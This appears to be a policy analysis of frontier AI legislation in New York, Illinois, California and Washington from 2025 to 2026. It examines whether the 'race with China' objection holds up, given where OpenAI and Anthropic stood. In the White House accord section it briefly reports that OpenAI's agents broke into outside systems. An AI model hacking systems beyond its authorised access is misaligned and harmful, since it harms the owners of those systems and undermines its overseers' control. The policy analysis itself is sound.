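Most of the opponents who wrote to Albany in May and June 2025 argued that the state would lose business. Eight technology and policy groups and one policy analyst signed a letter on 12 May, published as R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They warned that testing and audits would bring "friction and delay into the innovation cycle" and endanger a state industry of more than 2,000 AI startups. The letter does not mention China, although one signatory, the SIIA, had warned Newsom about national security and foreign models a year earlier.

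The same groups complained that the bill would regulate developers "irrespective of their physical location". They were thinking of developers in other American states, but on paper such a law also applies to developers in China. Their complaint is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that foreign rivals escape the law.

About 30 investors, including Newsom's ally Ron Conway, gave a more specific reason to expect delay than OpenAI had in its letter to Newsom. In a letter printed in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), they wrote that compulsory audits would create "severe bottlenecks" because there were few qualified AI auditors. A shortage of auditors could plausibly hold up a release, but the investors did not say how many there were or how long a developer might wait for one. They also feared that companies would leave for "other states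 and countries", but did not name any.

The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, predicted that providers of free models would forbid New York companies to use them. Its campaign page later warned that the act would limit access to "US-developed AI models". This warning matches the first half of Ion Stoica's argument about SB 1047, that companies would lose access to American open-source models and then turn to Chinese ones.

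NetChoice, a trade association, came closer to the race objection when it asked Hochul for a veto. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) wrote that other nations were adopting "more pragmatic AI governance" and that the bill risked "ceding American leadership", with consequences for national security. He did not name those nations, and the only foreign rules he described were the European Union's, which he considered worse for growth.

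In November the super PAC network Leading the Future, which was about to campaign against Bores's run for Congress, made the full argument that laws like the RAISE Act would "slow American progress and open the door for China" (quoted in Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The group's ads to Manhattan voters a few weeks later didn't mention China. The group's claim didn't include an estimate of the delay, and it was about a version of the bill that covered more Chinese companies than the one Hochul was about to propose.

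### Hochul's rewrite

In New York a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. On 9 December 2025 Hochul sent the sponsors a version of the RAISE Act that replaced the original text with an almost word-for-word copy of SB 53. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), AI companies and startups had been asking for a bill closer to California's. She signed the act on 19 December and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026.

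| | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Standard deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
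| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors recovered other provisions besides the 72-hour deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that a developer must report an incident it reasonably believes has happened, and that its safety plan must say in "detail" how it will handle each risk. The Department of Financial Services also gained a new AI office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to write and enforce rules as broad, so officials could make the law more demanding later.

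New York's final law probably has no audit requirement, though accounts conflict. The bill required annual independent audits when trade groups attacked it in May 2025. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the legislature passed a similar requirement and that negotiators later removed it, but Andrews lists only annual safety reviews in the passed version. The Springfield Business Journal wrote that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough. Two law firms that compared the final statutes, Davis Wright Tremaine and Latham & Watkins, found no audit requirement in New York's.

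The change in coverage matters most for the race objection. Route Fifty reported that the original test would have covered AI companies in countries like China that spend heavily but earn less. A source told Axios that Hochul's version had removed requirements that would have applied to future models from foreign developers like DeepSeek. Hochul made the law more one-sided by copying SB 53, as the industry had asked. Anyone mainly worried that the law would handicap only American companies should have wanted to keep the original test.

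Two provisions limit this effect. Frontier developers with lower revenue must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The revenue test also counts a developer's affiliates, so it would cover a Chinese company that belongs to a group as large as Alibaba. The gap in coverage is widest for independent developers such as DeepSeek.

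### Did moving towards SB 53 save the law?

Hochul made the rewrite a condition of signing, but she might well have signed a somewhat stronger bill. People close to the process told Transformer in October that they did not expect an outright veto, especially now that Newsom had signed SB 53. They expected industry pressure to weaken the bill, and it did. Still, Hochul had a credible threat, because the bill would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year.

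SB 53 made a frontier AI law look normal in New York, since the state with the most AI companies already had one and Anthropic, a leading developer, had endorsed it. It also gave companies that disliked the RAISE Act a weaker text to ask for. Bores said afterwards that some in the industry had tried to present SB 53 as "the ceiling on AI safety". Anthropic had wanted a stronger law, but its endorsement still helped make SB 53 seem an acceptable limit.

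In her approval message, Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). In her public statement, she praised the "unified benchmark" that New York and California had created while the federal government lagged behind (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The first point is about clarity and the second answers the objection that state laws create a patchwork, but neither deals with foreign competition.

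OpenAI and Anthropic told the New York Times that they supported the signed law, partly because two large states now had similar rules. Chris Lehane, who had warned Newsom in August that "inconsistent standards" would benefit Chinese companies, called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction", though he still preferred a federal standard. If the duties in SB 53 were themselves helping China, a second state with the same duties would make things worse, so his statement suggests that OpenAI objected more to inconsistency than to the duties.

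This support is weaker evidence about how burdensome these laws are than Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. By December 2025 the companies already had to prepare for California's law, and a near-copy adds little work. A developer could consider SB 53 a serious burden and still be relieved that New York's law required almost nothing new.

Some opponents also softened their positions. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, said the alignment with California would reduce the patchwork of state laws. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had committed at least $300,000 to fighting AI regulation in the state that year. Its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* supported the law's intent and thanked Hochul for her changes, but complained that the act added to a "growing patchwork" for small developers. The act applies only to developers that train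 models above the computing threshold, so most small developers are exempt.

The political campaign against Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, did not produce a clear opponent of the law either. Micah Lasher, who beat him in the June 2026 congressional primary, had co-sponsored the act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted.

New York will not have evidence of the RAISE Act's real cost for some time, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. By November 2026 the state had opened a registration portal for large developers and founded a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit the same month (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

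### OpenAI and Anthropic fall out over liability in Illinois

In Illinois the two companies first took opposite sides on SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced on 4 February 2026. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability when their models caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection extended to cases in which AI helped someone create or use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

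OpenAI backed the bill in April, and Anthropic opposed it the same month. Cesar Fernandez, who works on Anthropic's state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic's opposition is consistent with its 2024 proposal that developers share liability for some catastrophes.

Anthropic's opposition seems to go partly against its own interest, since the bill would have protected Anthropic too. But Anthropic also had something to gain by opposing it. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals loses an advantage when careless companies aren't held liable, and Anthropic has a reputation for safety to protect. Still, legislators can learn less from OpenAI's support, because most companies want to face fewer lawsuits.

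The bill was still in the Illinois Senate when OpenAI announced its support, according to PPC Land, and it is unclear what happened to it afterward. Regardless of the outcome, the bill would be a poor test of what a developer's endorsement can achieve, because another leading developer was publicly attacking it.

### Illinois brings back the audits

Both companies supported SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed into law on 6 July 2026. It draws heavily on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, borrowing the $500 million revenue threshold and New York's fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main addition is that an independent third party must audit each large developer every year. The first audits are due from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer crosses the threshold if that is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety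 Law* (2026), the law also sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports.

Few Illinois legislators, if any, voted against SB 315 because of its audit provisions. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

TechNet, the trade group that had opposed both of Scott Wiener's bills, objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Meta had made a similar complaint about SB 1047. This is a reasonable concern about the quality of audits, but it doesn't depend on competition with China.

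OpenAI's support for SB 315 is more informative than its support for the RAISE Act, because the bill's compulsory outside audit was neither copied from California's law nor something the companies already had to do. A company that expected audits to make it lose its lead over Chinese developers would have had good reason to side with TechNet. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which included annual audits too, but that bill would also have let the state block a release.

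But the audits were designed to be manageable for developers. NYU Stern explains that auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and the developer still decides what to commit to in that framework. An annual compliance check also need not delay any particular model, unlike the pre-release testing that New York's investors had feared. The companies have almost 18 months between the signing and the first deadline. Their support suggests that audits of this kind would not slow them much, but it is weak evidence about the delay from an audit that a model must pass before release.

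A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI accepted the predictable expense of audits in a state where it had just sought protection from unlimited liability. The blog anintent, which relayed OpenAI's praise for the legislature's "thoughtful framework", argued that companies can pay for audits but fear liability far more. This explanation is a guess about motive, but it is consistent with OpenAI's support for both bills. Whatever the motive, OpenAI evidently considered the expense tolerable.

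StateScoop reported that Anthropic praised the law for adding "independent verification" to transparency. Pritzker said that because the federal government was unwilling to act, states had a responsibility to protect people while "still harnessing the unique potential of the technology". Hochul and Newsom also cited federal inaction as a reason for their states to legislate.

### California's two laws of September 2026

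Newsom signed two more bills in September 2026, both about who checks AI companies' claims. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to write voluntary safety standards. The bill also sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, according to CIO Dive. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

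The two laws address a weakness that opponents had identified in other states. New York's investors had called the auditing profession "nascent at best", and TechNet had complained in Illinois that there was no certification. A public registry could help with both problems, including for developers that need an auditor to comply with Illinois's law. The laws also take up the advice on independent evaluation from Newsom's experts, which SB 53 had mostly left out.

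Senator McNerney said in a press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bills. Gizmodo described the bills as regulation that the AI industry had approved, which implies that a law the companies like cannot require much of them. That is largely true of SB 813, because its standards are voluntary and a developer that ignores them does not break the law. OpenAI's support is therefore almost no evidence about the race objection, since nobody needed to fear that voluntary standards would be a unilateral handicap.

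Industry approval does not necessarily make the laws useless. An auditor registry can make audits harder to fake, and a careful developer may want that as much as its critics do. The danger is that companies will cite voluntary standards as a reason not to impose compulsory ones, as some had cited SB 53 in New York.

Lehane's statement on the signing reveals more than OpenAI's support for these bills. He said OpenAI would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Thirteen months earlier, he had asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race under regulations that impeded innovation.

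This is a large change of tone, but it doesn't contradict the race objection, which is to slowing down while Chinese developers continue. Lehane accepted a slowdown through international arrangements, which could bind those developers too. OpenAI had become more willing to slow down in principle, but it had not said that a state could safely make it do so.

### From one developer to two

The table compares the companies' positions on the main state bills since 2024. SB 1047 is included because it is still the clearest example of a vetoed frontier AI bill that had some support from developers.

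| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Most demanding feature for developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Opposed | Hedged approval | Duty to withhold a dangerous model | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | No registered position | Endorsed | Binding safety frameworks | Signed in 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Supported the signed law | Criticised the earlier bill, supported the signed law | 72-hour incident reports | Signed in 2025 after a rewrite |
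| SB 3444, Illinois | Supported | Opposed | None (it limited liability) | In the Senate in April 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Supported | Supported | Annual outside audits | Signed in 2026 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Supported | Supported | None (the standards are voluntary) | Signed in 2026 |

Every bill that both companies supported became law, but this does not show that their support caused the bills to pass. New York legislators removed the strictest provisions before the companies gave their support, and SB 813 never included compulsory standards. Companies also have good reason to praise a bill that is going to pass anyway. No one in the Illinois House voted against SB 315, so OpenAI's support probably did not decide the outcome there.

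The three state laws on frontier developers all reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and all let developers write their own safety frameworks and decide whether to release a model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the laws "essentially a national framework". Their similarity weakens the patchwork objection, though reporting deadlines still differ and only one state requires an audit.

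OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accepted transparency rules, fast incident reports and annual audits, so an opponent who claims that any of these would give China the lead has to explain why the two companies disagree. Their support is not evidence about laws that would let a state stop a release, because neither company has supported one. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both contained such a rule, and neither became law in that form.

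The "joint support" also came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rest of the industry had not followed them. NYU Stern described a "fierce tech lobby," which included neither company, against the Illinois bill.

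## Did the race objection regain force in Washington?

The race objection gained influence in the White House but not in Congress. President Trump used it to justify an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and two months later his staff helped stop a frontier AI bill in Utah. But the Senate had voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and by early December 2026 Congress had not overridden any of those laws. The split between developers mattered less in Washington than in the states because OpenAI and Anthropic both preferred federal rules in principle, and Trump did not need either company's agreement to argue that the US was in a race with China.

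### The Senate rejects a ten-year ban

In mid-2025 a budget bill before the Senate contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, and treats the vote as a defeat for technology companies. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act less than three weeks earlier, and the moratorium would presumably have left Governor Hochul no reason to sign it.

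The moratorium fitted the race objection better than most later federal proposals. It would have freed American developers from state duties without imposing federal ones, which would have removed their unilateral handicap against Chinese competitors.

Anthropic could not have accepted the ban on the terms it later set out, because in July 2025 no federal law on frontier AI existed to replace the state laws. But one company's view can explain little of a 98-vote margin. Republicans controlled the Senate, and all or all but one of them voted to drop the ban. Senators who can see that they will lose often join the winning side, so the count probably exaggerates how strongly they opposed the ban. Still, if any senators believed that state laws would make America lose the race, at most one of them voted to keep the ban.

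### Trump's order of December 2025

Five months later, Trump tried to do by executive order some of what the Senate had refused to do by statute. In *Executive Order 14365*, signed on 11 December 2025, he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

He then complained that fifty different regimes are hard to comply with, especially for startups, that some state laws make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states regulate beyond their own borders. None of these complaints concerns foreign competitors, so the race is his reason for urgency, while much of his case against state laws rests on the patchwork of different rules. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*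 (2025) also opens with the patchwork.

Trump did not name China in the order, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, says he considered it too risky to let states impose a clutter of AI regulations during a race with China.

The order doesn't estimate how much any state law has slowed a developer or cite any company's experience. It also doesn't mention California, New York or catastrophic risk. The only state law it names is Colorado's, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. OpenAI's letter to Newsom offered little evidence, but it at least came from a company that would have to comply.

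The administration's conduct makes the race argument harder to take at face value. In the same month as the order, it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments.

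Amodei had argued in October 2025 that selling chips to China was the real danger to America's lead. An official could reply that it is useful for Chinese companies to depend on American hardware. But anyone who thinks the race is so close that a safety report could affect the outcome should presumably also worry about 880,000 chips.

### What came of the order

Trump gave federal agencies several ways to act against state laws. The information below on the results comes mainly from ABC News, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

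| Tool | What Trump ordered | What had come of it |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | Challenge state AI laws in court | Justice Department sought to join one company's suit against Colorado in April 2026 |
| Commerce Department list | Identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days | Still unpublished in spring 2026 |
| Broadband grants | Withhold some money from states with listed laws | No sign of this by mid-June 2026 |
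| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a disclosure standard for AI models that overrides state laws | Not due until after the Commerce list |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | Proposed statement in July 2026 |
| Recommendation to Congress | Draft a national framework that overrides conflicting state laws | White House framework of 20 March 2026 |

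The Federal Communications Commission's task bears most directly on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are mainly disclosure laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment. A requirement to publish a safety framework might fit that description if a court agreed that the state was compelling speech.

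On a First Amendment claim like that, the government would not have to prove that a law slows anyone down, so neither the race with China nor a statement from Anthropic that the law was cheap to comply with would matter much. But on a claim about interstate commerce, judges may weigh a law's burden against its benefits, and the government's lawyers would have to explain why OpenAI and Meta had praised SB 53 if it was so burdensome.

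The one case the administration joined concerned discrimination. Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and by 24 April the Justice Department (2026) had asked to join the suit. It argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups while allowing some measures that favour diversity. One official added that success in "the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation, but the legal claim did not rest on that.

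According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), the intervention appeared to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. ABC News nevertheless reported in June that the White House had given no indication that it would go to court against such a law. That is accurate only if joining another party's lawsuit doesn't count as going to court.

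No court ruled on Colorado's original law before Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on 14 May. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, though efforts to amend and delay the law were already under way when xAI sued.

No federal suit against the California, New York or Illinois law seems to have followed by December 2026. The equal protection argument would be of little use against those laws, which deal with catastrophic risk and do not regulate how developers treat different groups of people.

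Trump had made challenging state AI laws the task force's "sole responsibility". On 13 October 2026 the attorney general, Todd Blanche, merged it into a new body that mainly coordinates cases against criminals and foreign states that misuse AI, as ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes. The new body inherited the task force's staff and open cases and also handles civil lawsuits, so it can still sue a state, but it has many other duties.

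### A letter to Utah

The administration got further in Utah, without going to court. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had written a frontier AI bill much like SB 53, with the same computing threshold, $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It also required some chatbot providers to publish a child protection plan. A House committee approved it without dissent.

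On 12 February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The quoted part of the letter gives no reason, so Utah is better evidence that the president had influence than that the race objection did. The developers' views of SB 53 should have helped Fiefia, whose bill resembled it. But Republican senators had to choose between a colleague's bill and the wishes of a Republican president, and a developer's reassurance about compliance costs does not make that choice much easier.

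Democratic governors did not face the same choice. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Pritzker signed the stricter Illinois law the following July. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, told the Associated Press that her state is "pretty independent."

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, told the AP that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a June state Senate primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027.

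### Trump invokes the race against a voluntary measure

In May 2026 Trump cited the race with China in objecting to an order that AI companies seemed ready to accept. Under the order, which his staff had prepared, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could voluntarily let the government vet their best models for national security risks. Several companies had planned to send executives to the Oval Office for the signing on 21 May.

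Trump cancelled the event because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a version of the order the next month without a ceremony, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

A company might attend a signing to please the president even if it dislikes the policy, so the planned guest list does not prove enthusiasm. But Trump could call off the signing without any developer telling him that the draft would slow it down. A legislator in Sacramento who made the same claim might have had to answer Anthropic's letter to the committee.

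### The White House accord

Four months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems and other companies had admitted incidents of their own, Trump put his name to a safety document. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments:

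1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

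The third commitment is relevant to the race objection because outside audits are the most demanding duty in the Illinois law that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported. Google, Meta and xAI had now also agreed to outside assessment, at a meeting with a president who often talks about beating China. It would be awkward for any of them to claim later that an annual audit endangers America's lead.

A company can accept an audit it arranges for itself more easily than one a state enforces. The signatories set no deadline, and the four commitments do not require them to publish anything or report incidents to the government. SB 53 requires both. Like most coverage, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. Legislators can therefore learn from it what the companies will tolerate in principle, but much less about how burdensome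 a binding rule would be.

The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time, but did not specify state or federal ones. They later interpreted the accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Trump claimed there was "a lot of commonality" among the companies, and promised the same day not to "stifle" AI.

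That claim of common ground helps opponents of state laws. If every large developer has promised to police itself, a president can present a state law as unnecessary without mentioning China. The companies' earlier disagreement over SB 53 does little to weaken that argument, because Anthropic signed the accord too.

### Who wants one national rule?

Congress was considering whether one national rule should replace the state laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic had never disagreed as much about that as they had about SB 1047. Both preferred federal rules and had backed the request to the US government in "Pacing the Frontier", but Anthropic wanted to keep state laws until Congress passed something at least as strong.

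The White House asked for much less in its March framework, which sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of conflicting state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that it would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

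Far more state officials than AI companies pushed back. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze in a House draft. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court.

In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. Their letter cited the Hugging Face attack and asked Congress to preserve states' power to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws* (Steele, 2026) reported that they thought national security was at stake. Their case for regulating developers thus included a concern that opponents of SB 1047 had raised against regulation.

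These officials probably had more influence on Republicans in Congress than Anthropic did. Members have to work with their home state's attorney general and legislators, some of whom belong to their own party. By then Amodei was what Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman", so his support for state laws could even have made them harder for a Republican to defend.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold used in SB 53. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A court might have to decide whether an obligation already in force counts as "new". States would keep their rules on protecting minors and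 on how other businesses use AI.

A federal version of these duties would resolve the patchwork objection but not the race objection. Anyone who sincerely feared that the state duties helped China would also have to oppose the federal duties, or at least show that the federal ones were lighter.

The industry's best-known number in this debate also does not measure the race with China. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, 131 of which states had enacted in 2025, rather than the few that apply to frontier developers. Even if it were right, a legislator could not use it to judge whether SB 53 delays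 a new model.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, again argued for a single rule at a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026. He cited conflicting age-verification laws and differing definitions of AI products, which he thought would be hardest on small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". Fiefia, on the same panel, agreed that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

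### After the November elections

By the time of that debate, Schruers's side was in a weaker position. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaced the FRONTIER Act's ban on state duties with what she called "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

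A federal floor comes close to Anthropic's condition for giving up state laws. It should appeal less to OpenAI, because states could keep adding stricter rules. If the bill advances in that form, the two companies may have more to disagree about in Washington than they did in 2026.

Members of Congress still worried about China in late 2026, but mostly about its access to chips. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A member of Congress who wants to win the race can vote for such a ban without overriding state AI laws.

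Trahan still needs Republican votes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. That is short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need, and well short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto. Trump asked Congress for a single, light national standard, but Trahan's version would let every stricter state law stand.
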